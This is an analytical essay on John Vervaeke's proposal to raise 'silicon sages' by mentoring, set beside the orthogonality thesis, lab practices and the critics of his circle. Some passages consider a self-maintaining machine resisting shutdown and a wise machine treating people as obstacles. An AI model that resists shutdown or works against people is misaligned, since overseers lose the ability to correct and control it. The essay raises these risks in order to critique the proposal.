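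Vervaeke has the stronger argument here, because neither critic explained why a unity that arises in an embryo could never arise in anything else. But the analogy with raising children has a weakness that does not depend on metaphysics. Children respond to upbringing because they start out attached to the people who look after them, distressed by disapproval and capable of some sympathy. They also spend years too weak to do much damage. A machine would have these traits only if its builders gave them to it, so the builders would have to choose its dispositions before any mentoring could start, which is very close to the task Vervaeke says is hopeless.

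He is emphatic that it is. "Don't try and code into them rules and values," he says in the video, as quoted in *an interesting video about implications* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna. He objects partly because of the regress of rules described earlier, and adds that a machine able to transcend itself will get past its programming. But such a machine could also get past its upbringing, as people sometimes do. Vervaeke admits that there are no guarantees with children and says that mentoring is "the only game in town". A child's failed upbringing usually harms a limited number of people, but a machine much more capable than its teachers could do far more harm, and someone could copy it.

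Mentors must also be wise. Engineers could teach machines to be intelligent because examples of human intelligence are everywhere, but wise people are rare. Vervaeke concludes that people must become wiser and fill the internet, from which the models learn, with better material. This scarcity gives him hope because it would force developers to take wisdom seriously, though he concedes that it could equally persuade them not to bother. His hope is also in tension with his view that modern societies have lost the means of cultivating wisdom.

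### Would a wise machine be good to us?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Vervaeke accepts much of it, since he has always said that intelligence does not bring wisdom. He estimates that intelligence accounts for perhaps 30% of the variation in people's rationality, which is a correlation of about 0.55 (√0.30). By that estimate, more intelligent people tend to be more rational, with many exceptions.

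Vervaeke would answer Bostrom that a silicon sage is rational as well as intelligent, and that rationality includes caring about the truth. This doesn't solve the problem, because a machine could care about the truth without caring about anyone's welfare. The machine in Bostrom's well-known example, whose sole goal is to make paperclips, has every reason to want true beliefs about steel and about the people who might try to stop it. It could also be rigorous about its own errors and humble about how much it does not know.

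Vervaeke can reply that this machine values truth only as a means, whereas a sage would love truth for its own sake and love goodness too. But then the proposal depends on the love of goodness, which someone has to instill in the machine. He told his viewers in April 2023 that trying to give machines our values is "a weird project". Getting them to love the good is just as hard, and it also raises the question of whose account of the good to teach. He expects theology to help, and says it will become central again. Ryan Barton, the director of his foundation, argues in *A Courageous Response to the Theological Challenge of AI* that Christianity has resources vital for teaching AI to love the truth. A Buddhist or a secular humanist might well want to teach AI something different.

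The evidence that enlightened beings are kind comes from people such as Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha. These cases are selected, since people are called enlightened partly because they are kind. Less encouraging cases include the respected Japanese Zen teachers who supported their country's wars, documented in Brian Victoria's *Zen at War* (1997). Pageau also objected that traditional sages tend to be obscure people who do little besides give advice. He thought AI systems were much less likely to turn out that way, because they have enormous reach and rich owners.

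The three outcomes also leave out the one that worries safety researchers most, in which a machine cares deeply about something, is wise by its own standards, and sees people as an obstacle. During the conversation, somebody joked that the machines might ask people to leave. The second outcome is doubtful because a machine might fail to become enlightened if its builders had built it badly. In that case, the failure would not be evidence of anything special about human beings.

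### Needs of its own

Giving a machine needs also creates two problems that ordinary software does not have. The first is control, because a being that constantly works to keep itself in existence has a reason to resist being switched off. Vervaeke wants the machine to work to preserve itself because he thinks caring depends on it, but this would make mistakes in the machine's upbringing much harder to undo.

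The second is suffering. If things can go well or badly for a machine, it may be possible to hurt it, and a company could run thousands of copies. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, because of how much suffering it might produce. Vervaeke says in the video that people must at some point ask what it would be for these machines "to flourish for themselves". But that question needs an answer before anyone builds them. His main reason for building them is to make AI safer for people, and most of us would not think it wise to have a child for a reason like that.

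Vervaeke and his co-authors argued in their 2024 paper that no one can fully formalize a self-maintaining system. If they are right, no one could predict what an artificial organism would come to want. That would support Vervaeke's claim that fixed rules would fail, but it gives no reason to expect mentoring to succeed.

The paper also rules out anything that merely runs an algorithm, and in the 2024 conversation Vervaeke said that current language models cannot cross the threshold. He placed his hopes in artificial systems that make and maintain themselves, and mentioned graduate students who were working on self-sustaining chemical reactions that also solve problems. According to the description of his 2025 lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, language models have "forms of generalized intelligence" but lack embodiment and caring. So the machines he wants people to mentor do not exist yet. His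 advice about existing machines is mostly that people should become wiser and improve what the machines learn from.

### Who should do the mentoring?

Vervaeke and Coyne want the commons to raise AI because they do not trust governments or companies to do it. The commons is their term for the shared civic life in which neighbours watch out for each other's children and help one another in a snowstorm. Coyne, who took the idea from Vervaeke's discussions with Jordan Hall, says that the state and the market have merged over the past 70 years or so, and that people have lost sight of the commons beneath both. The proposal is that people welcome this new kind of being as they would a new neighbour, who learns how things are done on the street and gets asked for an opinion. Companies and states, by contrast, have incentives to use the machines. In the video, Vervaeke and his colleagues worry that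 pornographers and armies will be the main forces behind AI with bodies.

Pageau agreed about the incentives but was gloomier. He said competition for money drives AI development, so nobody listens to warnings, and he gave the example of Elon Musk, who called AI extremely dangerous and then started building his own. Pageau also feared that people would come to worship the machines and unknowingly hand power to the corporations behind them. Vervaeke answered that he knew people inside the companies who were listening to him. He put the chance of success well below 70% but significantly above zero. He had chosen the name "silicon sages" to discourage worship, since a sage, unlike a god, is humble before the same reality as everyone else.

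These replies are hard to reconcile with the commons argument. Employees of AI companies and investors tired of losses are both part of the market. Vervaeke's historical example of successful restraint is the limits on nuclear weapons, which states and their treaties imposed. And if giving machines bodies is as expensive as he says, neighbours cannot pay for it. The commons could still put pressure on governments and companies and provide good examples for machines to learn from, but "Mentoring the Machines" gives it a larger role than that.

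Schindler's most practical worry is that people will align themselves to the machines, much as psychiatry reinterpreted the mind to suit the drugs it had. AI will help design homes, bus routes and menus, and people who live among the products of a heartless intelligence may pick up its habits. Unlike most of the proposal, this concern applies to systems already in use, whether or not they are alive.

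### What the laboratories do

Developers have meanwhile tried something between programming and mentoring. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained its model in traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model writes several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit the trait, and Anthropic trains it on the rankings. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, and it explains its reasons to the model. This is close to how parents teach, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic took anything from Vervaeke.

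Anthropic's approach differs from Vervaeke's proposal in two large ways. It uses a language model with no body or metabolism, which on Vervaeke's theory should produce only an imitation of character. It also keeps some absolute prohibitions and, for now, asks the model to put human oversight ahead of its other values. A parent unsure how a child will turn out might do the same. Vervaeke presents a choice between hardwired rules and mentoring, which leaves out this mixture of the two.

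Spiritual language also appears in technical AI safety work. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed a British government programme to seek mathematical guarantees for AI systems, and in 2026 he titled a work *Alignment with Awakening*. The title pairs the same two ideas as Vervaeke's proposal, but that does not show that Dalrymple drew on it.

Microsoft has taken the opposite approach. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability and autonomy. Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, holds that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models trained to believe that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. He and Vervaeke agree that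 language models have no welfare to protect, but they disagree about whether anyone should build a machine that has welfare. Vervaeke presents each threshold as a choice, so his argument allows for Suleyman's refusal to build one.

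## The circle around Vervaeke and its critics

The audience for Vervaeke's lectures is the nearest thing he has to the commons that he wants to raise AI. Many people come to the series through podcasts. Lex Fridman told his podcast listeners that he highly recommends it. Jesse Damiani found the lectures during the pandemic and later interviewed Vervaeke for almost three and a half hours in *The Meaning Crisis*, an episode of the podcast Urgent Futures. Some viewers also join study groups. The Intellectual Explorers, a Meetup group, met weekly to discuss the series, and one week's assignment was six lectures, about six hours of video, that ran from early Christianity to Luther and Descartes.

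The Vervaeke Foundation supports the work, and its media director, Eric Foster, appears alongside Barton in the 2023 video essay. Teaching takes place at the Lectern, an online school. Entry-level members of its *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis, Together* can ask Vervaeke and his colleague Ethan Hsieh questions once a month, and students talk among themselves in a "Lounge". The episodes on Play Podcasts include one of these question sessions, from March 2026, and an introduction to a course combining Zen with Neoplatonism, a late ancient philosophy derived from Plato.

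Good figures for the size of the audience are hard to find. The best come from a thread on The Philosophy Forum, *Vervaeke-Henriques 'Transcendent Naturalism'*, in which Wayfarer (2023) introduced Vervaeke to the forum's members on 25 July 2023. The archived thread has 14,950 views and 148 comments. One person can view a thread many times, so the number of readers was probably a good deal smaller. The thread shows that interest extended beyond Vervaeke's own channels, but it is little help in estimating how many people watch the lectures.

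### LessWrong and the post-rationalists

The organizer of the LessWrong lecture club had not heard of Vervaeke until someone recommended the series. The club covered one lecture each weekday, so all 50 would have taken ten weeks. In *[Lecture Club] Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, the organizer explained that they were holding the club because the subject was close to the kind of rationality that interests people on LessWrong and was relevant to AI alignment, especially the problem of understanding an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

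The organizer explained the link with AI in a comment on the second lecture. Developers know how to build systems that search a huge range of options for the one with the highest score, the organizer wrote, but these systems are very prone to illusion because they do not check whether the score is the right one. Vervaeke's argument about AI starts from much the same worry, but he says the cure requires caring and a body, which the organizer's version does not need.

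Members also checked some details. The organizer thought Vervaeke had worded a claim about placebos badly, because "30 to 40% as effective as the medicine" is different from "30 to 40% better than nothing". Suppose 20 patients in 100 recover untreated and 60 recover with the medicine. With a placebo that is 35% as effective as the medicine, 34 would recover (20 + 0.35 × 40), but with one that is 35% better than nothing, only 27 would (20 × 1.35).

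Another member asked about flow, the state of complete absorption in a task. Vervaeke holds that its conditions (clear information, quick feedback and errors that matter) help people learn what causes what. The member asked why they wouldn't teach mere correlations just as well. The organizer answered that if a poisonous black berry makes you ill at once, a few trials will confirm the cause, but if the illness comes a day or two later, you cannot tell which of a dozen foods was responsible. This answers only part of the question, since quick feedback makes correlations easier to learn too. A better answer is that people in flow are usually acting, and people separate causes from coincidences by changing one thing and seeing what follows.

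The organizer's most useful addition is about community and draws on Dragon Army, an experimental house where eleven people lived together. Roughly all eleven came to the mandatory events, but only two or three came to the voluntary ones, even though they had all chosen to live there. The organizer suggested that modern activities give people little meaning partly because people can so easily choose something else. One house is very weak evidence, but the point is awkward for Vervaeke because his remedy depends on community, and most members of his own community take part online and can easily leave.

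LessWrong as a whole did not take up Vervaeke's work. One member complained in the discussion of *Episode 50* that the lectures "just seem to go on and on". LessWrong's topic page on Vervaeke describes coverage of his work there as slight, but it mentions only one earlier reference, which suggests that the description predates the club. The forum did advertise *The Meaning Crisis*, a talk by a member called Vaniver that drew on the series and discussed past and possible new solutions to the crisis.

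The overlap is closer among post-rationalists, a loose label for people who came out of the online rationalist community and give more weight to practice, ritual, the body and spirituality. Many of them read Chapman. In *A Meaningful Article*, Stokdijk describes spending many hours on Chapman's website before discovering Vervaeke in 2019. Andrew Conner, who compared the two in an April 2026 essay, came across both when "a lot of things were breaking for me" and found them very useful.

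In conversation with Conner, Chapman praised the four kinds of knowing and the idea of serious play, and agreed that people need practices as well as theory. But Chapman thinks Vervaeke's account of how relevance realization works is "probably wrong". Chapman did doctoral work on relevance, so this criticism counts for more than most, but Chapman did not explain it in the conversation.

Conner suggested that Vervaeke mainly helps people at one stage of life. The psychologist Robert Kegan described a step in which people stop taking their identity from a group and start living by a system of their own, and a later step in which they use systems without treating any of them as final. Vervaeke's set of practices could help with the first step. Chapman found this plausible, but didn't know Vervaeke's work well enough to be sure. If Conner is right, some of Vervaeke's most grateful followers will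 probably outgrow him. Vervaeke himself says that a good teacher wants this to happen.

Others in this part of the internet are less patient with the idea. Rao, in *The Meaning Crisis Conspiracy*, jokes that somebody invented the meaning crisis to hide the difference between "morbidly thinky" people and everybody else. The joke is about the idea in general, but it fits the British survey figures fairly well, because people who make and listen to three-hour podcasts about meaning may have a problem that most people don't share.

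### Sensemakers and Christians

"Sensemaking" is a loose network of podcasters and writers who hold long dialogues about how to understand a confusing world. Its members include Jordan Hall, the entrepreneur with whom Vervaeke tried out his ideas about AI. Vervaeke's later work shares much of the network's style, in which two or three people develop an idea together instead of debating it. Members know that this can seem too agreeable. Emerge's *Vervaeke vs. McGilchrist* promises an "epic battle" with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, then scolds anyone who clicked in the hope of conflict, since the two were obviously going to agree. The same post mentions that Bonnitta Roy, another member, regularly complains that everyone in the network is a bit too "prosocial".

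The religious circle overlaps with this one. The psychologist and author Jordan Peterson taught at the University of Toronto, like Vervaeke, and has interviewed him several times, once with Pageau in *Deeper Yet Into The Weeds*. Vervaeke and Christopher Mastropietro, his co-author on the zombie book, have also appeared on Pageau's The Symbolic World, which has its own members' community and sells courses, including one on Tolkien. Listeners evidently see a single scene, since the website that carries transcripts of many of Vervaeke's talks is named Petersonsphere, after Peterson.

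The people in this scene agree that something has gone wrong with meaning, but they disagree about religion. Pageau discussed the crisis with Vervaeke as the breakdown of a "binding web" that Christianity used to offer. On that view, the obvious remedy is to go back to church. Vervaeke admires Christian thinkers but wants practices that people can adopt without believing in the supernatural, and he presents the course on Zen and Neoplatonism as training in perception, without a creed. Chapman, who teaches Vajrayana, a form of Tantric Buddhism, goes further. He says that hardly anyone born after 1971 can really believe the Christian story, and that on the whole we are better off without such all-embracing stories.

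The Christians have one practical advantage here, which is that a parish expects people to turn up, and it looks after the old and buries the dead whether or not the conversation is interesting. If Dragon Army is any guide, a "religion that's not a religion" will also need obligations of some kind, and Vervaeke has said much more about practices than about obligations.

The disagreement extends to AI. In Petersonsphere's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, Pageau said his daughter's school had forwarded a Quebec government survey asking pupils whether they would confide in an AI counsellor, on the grounds that a machine has no human prejudices. Pageau thought the officials were already placing the machine above people, which he sees as the start of idolatry. Vervaeke shares the fear of idolatry but thinks a wise machine could be part of the answer. Someone who believes that only God can take the place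 of an idol has little reason to agree.

Some of his interviewers come from outside the religious right. Musing Mind's *The Cognitive Science of Capitalist Realism* is a conversation about how economic policy shapes people's minds and how commerce works against wisdom. On Premier Unbelievable's *The Meaning Crisis Explained*, the poet and priest Malcolm Guite agreed with much of Vervaeke's diagnosis and traced the crisis to the modern split between mind and world.

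### How people received the AI work

William Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, was one of the first people outside the circle to respond to the video essay. Benzon published *An interesting video about the implications of current AI (GPT)* on 23 April 2023, after watching only half an hour, and had doubts about posting it at all. The video's title called Vervaeke an "Internationally Acclaimed Cognitive Scientist". Benzon thought this was a tacky thing to say about oneself and, after a quick web search, was sceptical that it was true. Vervaeke's habit of referring to himself in the third person also put Benzon off.

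Benzon was more favourable on the substance. In the notes, Benzon singled out Vervaeke's distinction between intelligence and rationality as interesting, and agreed that AI challenges our sense of what we are and that the resulting confusion may lead people to misjudge and misuse AI. Benzon wrote only "What do I think about this? Hmmmm." next to Vervaeke's statement that the response must ultimately be theological.

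Benzon objected mainly to the amount of talk about autopoiesis and emergence, which Benzon tends to regard as "stand-ins for things we don't understand". This is a little unfair to autopoiesis, which has a fairly definite meaning in biology. But it is a reasonable objection to how Vervaeke uses the word, because the biology of cells does not show that self-maintenance leads to a love of truth.

Vervaeke and Coyne gave friendly interviews about the book to the essayist Meghan Daum on The Unspeakable Podcast and to the physicist Brian Keating on Into the Impossible. They are described in Keating's programme notes as "two extraordinarily bright minds in the field of artificial intelligence", which overstates their expertise in AI, since Coyne is an editor and Vervaeke mainly studies human cognition. According to the same notes, Coyne has worked on 374 books that earned more than $150 million.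 That is a good reason to expect a readable book, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

A general web search for reviews of "Mentoring the Machines" turns up interviews, author pages and bookshops, but no assessment by an AI researcher or academic philosopher. There may be reviews in journals or newspapers, which such a search can easily miss. The nearest substitute is Vervaeke's conversation with Schindler, a philosopher who had thought hard about the essay and rejected one of its main premises. Vervaeke told him that many people had "hammered" him for comparing AI to the atomic bomb. He stood by the comparison, saying that in both cases people released a power before they understood the science.

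The lack of reviews is not strong evidence against the proposal, because half of the planned book seems never to have appeared and few researchers review two-hour videos. But it means that the people best placed to find technical mistakes have mostly not looked for them in public.

### "Decoding the Gurus"

The most persistent outside critics are the psychologist Matthew Browne and the anthropologist Christopher Kavanagh, whose podcast, Decoding the Gurus, examines what they call secular gurus. Their episode *John Vervaeke and Jordan Peterson* (2024) is about a conversation on the Gospels, Neoplatonism and the fall of Rome, probably The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *The Meaning Crisis* (2024). In September 2025 they spent two more episodes on a discussion among Peterson, Vervaeke and Hall. It matches The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *A Dialogue So Dangerous, It Just Might Bring You Wisdom*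 (2025), released that March.

Their programme notes criticise the three men through satire. The first of the 2025 Decoding the Gurus episodes covered the men's discussion of conscience, normativity, quests, self-sacrifice and "the ultimate unifying meta-narrative", along with Plato, Jung and martial arts stances. In *A Sense-Making Odyssey, Part 2*, Kavanagh and Browne (2025) joke about how many concepts the three can "stretch to breaking point". They also mock the "biblical scaffolding", the free use of metaphor, and the way the speakers turn ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive opportunities for action, into a means of mystical ascent.

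One of their examples is Vervaeke's explanation of how "finite transcendence" connects to "inexhaustible intelligibility". The ugly phrasing does express an idea, which is that people can always outgrow their present understanding while remaining limited, and that there is always more of the world to understand. Chapman recognized the essence of Vajrayana in a similar passage of Vervaeke's about the sacred as inexhaustible. But Vervaeke goes from the near-truism that there is always more to learn to the bold prediction that a powerful machine would become humble on discovering this, and his grand vocabulary makes it easy to miss how much more he is claiming.

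Kavanagh made a more careful version of the criticism on Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026). He said that Peterson often presents well-supported findings alongside speculative interpretations, so listeners who check the findings give the speculation more credit than it deserves. He was talking about Peterson, but Vervaeke's use of the Yakult poll poses a similar risk, because an audience that has just heard a scientist discuss real research has no reason to suspect that a figure comes from a yoghurt drink's publicity campaign.

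By Kavanagh's own list of traits, however, Vervaeke is at most a partial guru. His theory covers everything from zombies to computers, and his school charges for membership. But Kavanagh also lists conspiracy-mongering and grievance, which fit Vervaeke poorly because he traces the meaning crisis to long-dead thinkers such as William of Ockham. Kavanagh says that responsible experts qualify their confidence, and Vervaeke often does, especially about his own AI project. Kavanagh adds that the internet makes gurus easier to leave as well as easier to find. That ease of leaving makes Vervaeke's circle less worrying, but it also makes the circle a weak substitute for a church.

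The charge of mere wordplay does not apply to the papers on relevance realization, which define their terms and describe particular trade-offs, and from which computer scientists have built software. It applies somewhat better to the 2017 history, which links plague, theology and astronomy with few tests of causation, and to the use of Gödel in the 2024 paper.

It is mainly in the dialogues that speakers agree with each other instead of testing their claims. Even when Vervaeke and Schindler disagreed sharply about living minds, neither proposed an observation that might settle the question. The papers are peer reviewed, but they too contain more theory than experiment. A recent episode of Upfire Digital's *Dr. John Vervaeke*, the official podcast feed, discusses a published framework in which ease of thinking, insight, flow and mystical experience are different scales of one process. Researchers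 could test this, because if it is true, people who have more insights should also have more flow and perhaps more mystical experiences, other things being equal.

Vervaeke's defenders can say that critics are judging a conversation as if it were a paper. Vervaeke told Pageau and Schindler that he would be happy if his essay only got people to raise questions as they were doing. The LessWrong organizer suspected that some of the important content of the lectures was not in the words, which fits Vervaeke's view that most knowledge is not propositional. This defence is fair for a lecture on meditation but poor for advice about whether to build living machines, because anyone acting on that advice needs reasons they can check.

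A drift toward religious conservatism is harder to establish. Browne and Kavanagh joke that "Dialogos", Vervaeke's term for this kind of shared inquiry, might fill a "religious-shaped void". He does associate with conservative Christians and talks of aligning machines to God. But he uses "God" in a non-theistic sense, the Lectern teaches Zen, and he blames capitalism for some of the damage to meaning. The evidence shows a change in his vocabulary and partners more clearly than a change in his beliefs.

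*Counter perspectives on John Vervaeke* is a gentler critique, but its concern may matter more for AI. It warns that talk of awakening can divide people into the awakened and the asleep, and so become a "spiritual meritocracy". Vervaeke holds that only wise people can mentor machines well and that wise people are rare. He may be right about both, but he also runs a school that teaches wisdom, so his circle should not be the one to decide who qualifies.
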